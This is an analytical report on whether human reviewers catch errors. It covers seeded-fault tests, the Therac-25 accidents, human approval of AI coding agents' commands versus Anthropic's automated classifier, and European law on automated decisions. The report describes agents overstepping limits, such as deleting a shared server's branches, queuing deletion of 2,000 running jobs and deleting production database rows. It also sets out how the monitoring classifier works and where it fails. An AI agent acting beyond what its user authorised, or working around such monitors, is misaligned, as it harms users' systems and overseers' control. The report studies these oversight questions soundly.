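The inspector general's office issued the final report of its newest audit in November 2025, after covert tests at checkpoints. DHS had classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026). The office said it had still received no formal response. DHS and the TSA call the inspector general's account misleading, say they have carried out all the recommended steps, and cite more than 1,000 tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

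The finding reportedly concerned shoes, which passengers have been allowed to keep on since July 2025. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Tammy Duckworth's office, quotes a press report that some of the TSA's body scanners can't scan shoes. TIP could not have revealed this, even if screeners had perfect scores, because it puts fake threats only into X-ray images of baggage.

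### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a supervisor plants 20 faulty invoices and a clerk catches 17. The observed catch rate is 85%, but another 20 would probably give a different figure. The textbook margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of planted invoices. Here it gives 85% plus or minus 16 points, a range that extends above 100%. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a 95% interval of 64% to 95%, so the clerk could be missing anywhere from about one error in twenty to about one in three.

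The table shows the interval for larger tests with the same 85% result.

| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% | 31 points |
| 40 | 34 | 71% to 93% | 22 points |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% | 14 points |
| 200 | 170 | 79% to 89% | 10 points |

For an interval of five points either side, the textbook formula gives n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196, so the supervisor would need 176 more seeds. If ten points either side is good enough, the supervisor would need only 29 more, for a total of 49.

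The accounts office in the first section planted 20 invoices a month, so it would need about ten months to plant the 200 required to measure one clerk to within five points, and the clerk may have changed by then. An average screener at the European airport would get 200 fake threats in about three and a half months.

Small tests are still worth running because 20 seeds are enough to expose rubber-stamping within a month, though they can't separate a good reviewer from a fairly good one. A clerk who approves everything unread will catch none of the 20, and one with a true catch rate of 20% has less than a 1 in 300 chance of catching at least half.

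Seeding more errors doesn't correct the measured hit rate if the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. The European airport had 1.2 million TIP results, enough to measure its average hit rate with extreme precision, but that rate was still higher than the rate for real objects.

### Planted faults in AI-written software

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposed a similar test for people who review software that AI models write, secure and test. He would track reviewers' catch rate on planted faults over time, and measure it without the AI's help to see whether they have kept the skill. He would also compare how often they overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. By his standard, somebody who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. He would keep the planted faults secret and change them regularly, since anyone who learns them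 can prepare for them. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment.

Its most useful idea is to divide the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults by their miss rate on independently planted faults, which shows how much easier the planted ones are to catch. If a reviewer misses 30% of the AI's own faults and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the 90% score on planted faults greatly overstates how well the reviewer catches the AI's own. That could happen because the reviewer reads the AI's explanation first and adopts its assumptions. A rough equivalent for the European airport, dividing the miss rate on real objects by the miss rate on fake images, is about 2. The ratio is hard to calculate because somebody has to find the AI's own faults by other means before anyone can count how many the reviewer missed.

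Ghanem wants the ratio separately for each class of fault, with confidence intervals. Ten classes at 196 planted faults each would take nearly 2,000. A reviewer who handles 20 code changes a day, with faults planted in 3% of them, would need more than 14 years to see that many. A team of 30 could do it in about half a year, so the method suits teams better than individuals. The same is true of an experiment in which researchers showed each software tester a single planted command.

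Software firms would also need a way to remove planted bugs before release. In TIP, the X-ray machine removes the fake weapon whatever the screener does, but a planted bug that a reviewer approves will stay in the program unless something takes it out.

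## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, stopped so often that its operators got used to restarting it without knowing what was wrong. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine paused after a minor fault, and the operator could press P, for "proceed", up to five times before it required a full reset. The screen showed a code such as "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article.

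In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, went in for his ninth radiation treatment, which should have given him 180 rads. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", and the display showed that he had received only a small part of the dose. The operator, at a console outside the shielded room, pressed P to restart the beam. But a software error had already produced a concentrated beam that overloaded the sensors, so they gave a low reading. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault gave another patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

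Habit was part of the trouble. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, and that her training had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. But even an operator who stopped to think at every pause would have had only a malfunction number and a false reading to go on. Leveson and Turner concluded that a manufacturer can't leave verification to operators without giving them some means of detecting errors.

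Like the Therac-25 operators, programmers who supervise AI coding agents press a key to proceed, often many times a day, but they can at least see what they are approving.

### Permission for every command

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs software for a programmer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents work in a loop. The model plans a step, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. The harness can include approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person agrees.

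Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, used to stop by default and ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. To fix a broken login page, it might edit two files, install a package, run the tests, edit one file again, rerun the tests, delete a temporary folder and save the result to the team's shared code, which would require eight approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Answering 200 prompts would take 50 minutes at 15 seconds each, with the agent idle throughout, and just over three minutes at one second each.

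Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any Python program, and so allow almost anything a command can do. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Instacart's security chief describes users who repeatedly say yes without reading and eventually tell the agent to stop asking.

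The prompts properly settle only two of the seven questions about review scope. The software determines which commands the user sees, and the user can refuse any of them. But the user may not know whether to check that a command is harmless, that the task needs it or that it is the best way to do the job. The evidence is the command itself, which doesn't necessarily show what it will affect. Nobody sets a review time for each prompt or says whom to ask about a doubtful one, and generally nobody checks the user's decisions.

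### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and took this to suggest that many were clicking through reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it, as it was for the invoice clerks in the first section. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that command and approve 99.9%, more than Anthropic's users did. The table compares four imaginary reviewers who each get 1,000 prompts.

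| Reviewer | Refusals | Approval rate | Chance of catching the dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous command | 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Refuses it and 29 harmless commands that don't suit the task | 30 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 commands at random | 30 | 97% | 3% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two reviewers with a 97% approval rate are very different. If dangerous commands are this rare, nearly all the commands that real users refused must also have been harmless, so the 3% refusal rate mostly measures how often people want something done differently.

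Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%, so the share of refusals fell by more than half between the two posts. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have got better at doing what they wanted, or Anthropic may have counted differently. The growing number of allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove the most routine prompts and leave the ones more likely to deserve a refusal.

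### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command by planting one, much as airports insert fake weapons into scans. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

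The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
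| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person also approve whatever the automated check allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to catch as well. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers tend to miss the same things, as the three people who approved Citibank's payment did.

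Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. People in the industry call the testers' decline approval fatigue, the loss of attention as one request follows another. Some of the drop may have another cause, since testers who raced through more prompts may have been less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point.

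Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, even if it caused the whole drop in the catch rate, because testers already missed 83% early in a session. Fewer prompts might have raised the later catch rate from 5% to 17%, which would still be poor. Testers may have missed the rest because they did not understand the commands, did not read them, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm.

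### Would programmers do better on their own code?

Programmers may catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the paid testers caught, because their own files are at risk and they know what they asked for and which folders matter. But they may also catch fewer, because people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real one might look routine. To match auto mode, programmers would have to catch about six and a half times as many as the testers did.

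Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. An agent that doesn't stop for permission can work for hours, and the company says auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging). It published the experiment in the same article that announced auto mode as the default. But it also reported the study's conditions and raw counts, so readers can work out how little the testers would have added.

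Its other comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers use), occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the people and tasks may differ between the two groups. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. This comparison supports the experiment but wouldn't be convincing on its own.

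### Why users reject 39% of plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. At least three other explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

Reviewers may reject plans more often than single commands because plans are more often wrong. An agent can misread a request for a faster search page in many ways, or choose a different method from the one the user had in mind. A command to run the tests gives a reviewer little to disagree with. If so, both careful and fairly careless reviewers would reject far more plans than commands.

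Also, rejecting a plan is often an ordinary step in working out what to build, as when a user replies "use the existing database instead." It takes little effort, and the agent returns with a better plan. Refusing a command halfway through a task, however, interrupts work that the user has already agreed to.

Plans are also easier to read than commands. Someone who can't tell what a long shell command will delete may still notice that a plan includes a step they don't want. Bainbridge thought people could still judge a computer's decisions at a higher level, which is roughly the level of a plan.

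If the difference is attention, the most likely reason is that a user sees perhaps one plan per task but dozens of commands. Anthropic could test this by planting a harmful step in some plans, as it did with commands. If people caught 60% of the harmful steps, that would be a good reason to move their effort from commands to plans. We can't conclude this from the 39%, for the same reason that we can't infer carelessness from the 97%.

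Approving a plan also wouldn't protect a user from how the agent carries it out. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some based on their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to "clean up old branches" would probably have looked fine to the user.

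### The automated check and its limits

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user had chosen another setting. In October it announced that it would extend this to most of its apps. Enterprise customers could still choose, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

According to Anthropic's earlier post, reading files and editing them inside the project skip the check, because reading changes nothing and a programmer can undo the edits. Most other actions go to a separate model called a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier checks whether the action breaks any of more than twenty rules, such as those against sending data outside the company or disabling logs,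 and if so whether the user authorised it. A fast first stage either allows or blocks the action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a slower second stage reasons about the action and can allow it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

Those rules come close to a full review scope. Anthropic has specified which cases the classifier reviews, what question it answers, what evidence it uses and when it escalates, and has measured its errors. It never specified as much for the people the classifier replaces. The experiment compared a model that had instructions with people who had only an approval prompt, so it is unknown how much better those people would have done with a precise question.

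The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 89% of those, it will block four or five harmless actions for every dangerous one. It would then make more errors than it prevents, but after a wrong block the agent usually just has to try again. The check is therefore worthwhile if letting a dangerous command through is more than about five times as bad as a retry, and deleting a production database is clearly much worse than that.

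The classifier did worse on a small set of real cases than in the experiment. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request without saying it could overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant and could settle the question quickly if they read the approval prompt.

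The 52 cases can't show how often people do settle it, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They leave out actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its earlier post says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of such changes. This advice seems at odds with a catch rate of 13.6%. It may still be sound, since an engineer who reviews five changes a week to a system they run would plausibly do far better than a tester on the sixtieth prompt of the day. But Anthropic published no catch rate for careful reviewers, so its advice to rely on them in the most dangerous cases has less support than its advice against relying on other reviewers.

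### Amazon's preference for limits and identities

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon's security division, would remove human approval from a wider range of work. In June 2026 he told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). He compared them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false alarms. Sociologists and safety engineers call this normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice, as it did for the Therac-25 operators.

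Amazon relies on limited permissions instead. It forbids some destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), the head of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, adds that an agent should never have more access than the employee it works for. For instance, an agent that has to find slow queries in a database could get permission to read the tables but not change them. A command to delete the database would then fail even if nobody noticed it.

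The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had such a limit. According to Leveson and Turner, it contained the same software error, but independent circuits kept the beam from turning on in a dangerous state. When students at a Chicago radiation therapy school edited prescriptions in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses. The error was only a nuisance, and no operator had to recognise it. The manufacturer left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

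However, someone has to set limits for each task, and employees push for agents with broad access. Anthropic similarly says that sandboxes, closed environments in which an agent can do no outside damage, are safe but need configuring for every new capability. Limits also can't distinguish between two uses of the same permission, so an agent with a legitimate right to delete branches can delete the wrong ones. Brandwine doesn't claim that the arrangement is foolproof.

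The other half of Amazon's approach is to give each agent its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, rather than that Eric acted. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible if it causes an outage. This is arguably fairer than blaming whoever clicked yes on the hundredth prompt, because the deployer can choose the agent's task and perhaps its access. It is less fair to an employee whose company requires the agent and sets its permissions centrally.

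When press reports linked an AI tool to an outage of an AWS billing service in mainland China, Amazon denied that AI was the cause and attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked this answer for blaming the person's instruction and permissions but never the tool. If permissions are the main safeguard, whoever sets them is at least as responsible as the person using the tool.

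Amazon still uses human review. After incidents in which it lost orders, it added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This is compatible with Brandwine's argument, since reading one finished change is a different job from approving each command along the way. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports that Brandwine wants to avoid human approval at high speed rather than abolish human supervision.

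Like Anthropic, Amazon sells what it recommends. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reported that AWS introduced a service at its December 2026 conference to give every agent a verifiable identity. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Observer that customers who get their agents, infrastructure and security controls from one provider still need an independent way to test whether the controls work.

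### The case for keeping a person's approval

Few defenders of human approval want it for every command. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. AWS similarly warns its customers that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and that review is a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or possible consequences.

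The consequences of an action are probably the most useful part of an approval prompt. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which its computing clusters run software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier caught it. A person might have too if the prompt had appeared only for actions of that size and had read "this will end 2,000 running jobs" instead of showing the command. The warning in the Revlon case failed partly because it left out the amount.

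Some security managers want to keep people in the loop for now because their organisations aren't ready to do without them. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Erez Yalon of the software security firm Checkmarx said that many companies' security is too immature to hand over to AI. David Boda, the chief security officer of the British building society Nationwide, wouldn't let an agent lead its defences today but expects this may change. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, took the other side, saying that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. They were discussing defence against cyberattacks, where a delay of minutes can matter more than it does when a programmer is fixing a login page.

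Others value approval because it establishes who is responsible. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico argues that companies must be able to prove that a particular person authorised a high-stakes action. Yubico sells security keys that could supply that proof. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* adds that an approval should cover one exact action, expire if unused, and, for risky actions, require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a physical key.

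Such proof has the same weakness as the signatures that auditors distrust. An agent's user could tap a key 100 times a day as absently as they press Enter, and would then take the blame for decisions they hadn't really made. According to The Next Web, IBM has called human-in-the-loop arrangements "liability laundering" for a similar reason. Still, a physical tap takes more effort than a click, and it might make people stop and read if it were required only twice a week, for a payment or the deletion of customer data. None of these proposals includes a measured catch rate.

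### How would a company know when to stop asking?

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report, based on interviews with 154 executives, that recommends starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire". Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew about a way to measure that reliability. The company logs the AI's decisions, has a person say whether they would have made the same ones, and removes the person as agreement approaches 100%.

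High agreement between a reviewer and the agent can be misleading, because a reviewer who accepts the agent's decisions without checking them will agree with all of them. Asking the reviewer to decide first would solve that problem, but agreement could still be misleading because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an automated check that allowed everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time.

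A seeded test would give a better score by planting dangerous commands and comparing how many the person and the automated check each stop. Anthropic's experiment did this with strangers in a test environment. A company could repeat it with its own programmers and code, changing only the text of the approval prompt so that nothing harmful can run. It could also test routine commands and production changes separately, since Anthropic still recommends that a person approve production changes. If the company buys both the agent and the automated check from one supplier, it should choose the planted commands itself.

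## Human oversight in European law

European law on automated decisions protects people outside the organization that makes them, such as a driver who loses an account or an applicant who can't get a loan. These people take no part in the human review and rarely learn whether one happened. By contrast, when a programmer approves a dangerous command without reading it, the damage usually falls on the programmer's employer.

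Two EU laws contain the main rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions made without human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems in uses it treats as high-risk, such as hiring, lending and policing, but that requirement does not apply yet.

### Why "solely" rewards a nominal review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Irish regulator's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. An organisation that uses an exception must still protect the person, such as by letting them ask for human intervention. In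 *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing links the rule to human dignity because it keeps people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a lender's software rejects 50,000 applications a year. If the software decides alone, the lender needs an exception, has to explain the logic to applicants who ask, and has to pay staff to hear objections. If a clerk clicks Reject on each application, at five seconds each, the work takes 69 hours a year, and the lender can claim that a person decided. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect that most AI systems in use will involve a person somewhere and so fall outside these rights.

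Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). But the guidelines don't bind courts or specify how to prove that a review was more than symbolic.

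### Four Uber drivers in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that question in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and employees in its risk team then made the decision. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, Uber closed an account only if two of these employees agreed. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

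On paper, this review was better than Michigan's or Cigna's. The employees had a clear question to answer, some evidence that didn't come from the software, and the power to reject its finding. A lower court ruled for Uber on this point in March 2021.

On 4 April 2023 the appeal court overturned that ruling for three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *Uber / Drivers*, Uber had not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber could not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and it had not contacted the three drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The fourth driver lost his case because he had attended an interview before his account was closed, which the court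 thought made real human involvement plausible enough.

The court expected Uber to prove that the review was real, and two employees' names on a decision were not enough. Auditors also don't accept a sign-off alone as proof of review. Uber might have won if it had recorded what the employees looked at and how many of the accusations the software generated they rejected.

A court can easily verify a conversation with the driver, but a conversation is an imperfect sign of a real review. Michigan's agency also contacted the people it accused, then ran their answers through a logic tree. Two employees could also do a real review without phoning the driver, for example by spending an hour on the trip records and finding that a GPS fault explains the detours. The court didn't treat an interview as the only acceptable evidence, but it was the only evidence the court found persuasive.

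Because of the interview, the fourth driver also lost his right to an explanation, although the same software had flagged him. The court held that people can demand information about the logic of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. In linked rulings the same day, it required companies to disclose the factors behind such decisions and their rough weights, and it rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

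Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He notes that Austria's regulator granted a request for information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The final AI Act, adopted after he wrote, partly addresses this problem by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person took part.

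### The fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, as its French counterpart reported in *Automated decisions* (2026). The regulator found that no human was involved when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (CNA's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

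The fine applies when a company has no reviewer, while the 2023 ruling dealt with token reviewers. A cynical company could decide that a token reviewer is safer than none, because someone would then have to prove in court that the review was empty. Regulators could remove that advantage by fining companies for token reviews too.

In a newer Dutch collective action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software chooses which driver gets a trip and sets the driver's pay for it. Nobody could plausibly review these decisions one at a time. The outcome will probably depend on whether they affect drivers seriously enough to fall under Article 22 and whether an exception applies.

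### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused an applicant a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The lender, which was officially responsible for the decision, didn't know how the score worked, so the applicant couldn't get a full explanation from either of them.

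On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the test as whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise.

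The EU court's ruling makes it harder to rely on nominal human review than the Amsterdam ruling does. The Amsterdam judges examined what Uber's employees had done, whereas the EU court examined how closely the outcome followed the automated score. A lender can no longer rely on a clerk's formal freedom to ignore the score if the clerk never does so. The ruling also places duties on the company that designed the score and can explain it.

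*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the officers deferred to the system, just as it didn't prove deference among programmers approving a coding agent's commands.

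A lender could test whether its clerks defer to the score by attaching a poor score to 100 applications that they would clearly approve on the documents alone, then counting the refusals. Ninety refusals would show that the clerks defer to the score, while five would show that they make the decision themselves. If the applicants were real, the lender would have to correct the results before telling them. Neither court asked for such a test.

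### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The British law thus includes the condition that EU regulators had to add in guidelines and the Amsterdam court had to apply to particular facts. Anyone applying it must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, a concern close to the EU court's in SCHUFA.

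The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says that "human input needs to be meaningful", as quoted by Wilson and colleagues. Under its guidance on AI, reviewers should actively check recommendations instead of routinely applying them. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should consider other relevant factors as well as the system's output. The guidance covers the reviewer's power and evidence, and part of the question they have to answer, but it sets no minimum review time or required rate of catching errors.

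The UK law also gives organisations less reason to add token human review. Its restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide a human on request. A British lender can therefore admit that software decides and handle any objections, instead of having a clerk approve every rejection. However, applicants lose the general prohibition, and most people never object. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could make the test clearer or weaker.

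### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas the GDPR restricts decisions that lack it. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

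- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and notify others if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Otherwise, the deployer can organise oversight with its own staff as it likes.

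| Question | What the two articles specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases? | Every match, for some biometric identification | Every output, a sample or only alarms |
| What question? | A general aim: to reduce risks | What to decide about a single case |
| What evidence? | Enough to understand the system and its output | Whether any of it comes from outside the system |
| How much time? | Nothing | Everything |
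| What power? | To override any output and stop the system | Whether overriding harms the reviewer's career |
| When to escalate? | When the deployer suspects a serious risk | How many errors should raise that suspicion |
| Who checks the reviewer? | Nobody, though logs must exist | Whether anyone measures the catch rate |

The Act is strongest on overseers' power to intervene. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could not switch off the failing AI, but under the Act a hospital's overseers would need some way to do so. The Act is weakest on how much time reviewers have and on whether anyone checks their work. A deployer could give trained, authorised staff two seconds per case without breaching any specific clause, although a court might decide that such oversight was not effective.

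Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the logs must identify those people. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, though these are among the areas where a wrong match does the most harm.

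The word "separately" is useful because, as the EDPS explains, a second check can be organised in two ways. In a sequential check, one person decides and another reviews the decision, as at Citibank. In a parallel check, both judge without knowing the other's answer, so neither is influenced by a first opinion. But two officers who compare the same blurred picture with the same photograph may still make the same mistake.

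Some of the systems in earlier sections probably fall outside the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier think that SCHUFA's scoring is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of AI. If so, Michigan's logic trees and Cigna's list of matching codes almost certainly would not meet it either. The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

### The dates and the missing standards

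The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponement followed delays to the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance.

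These harmonised standards matter because the articles are general. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but the bodies had not published them when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk rules, including Article 14. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, worry that the Act simply asserts that oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define it in a way that makes this true. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

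A company preparing for December 2027 can already write down its answers to the questions in the table, but it can't be sure they will meet a later standard.

### Can a law make people aware of their bias?

Article 14 is, to Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They doubt that it will help much as written, largely because it gives the duty to address the bias to the wrong party. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the reviewer's working day, which also affect the bias. Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. A provider could respond by adding a warning to the manual against trusting the system too much, but such general warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

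Enforcement would also be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong decision doesn't prove that bias caused it, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Re-running the review as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine staff instructions or the time stamps on decisions.

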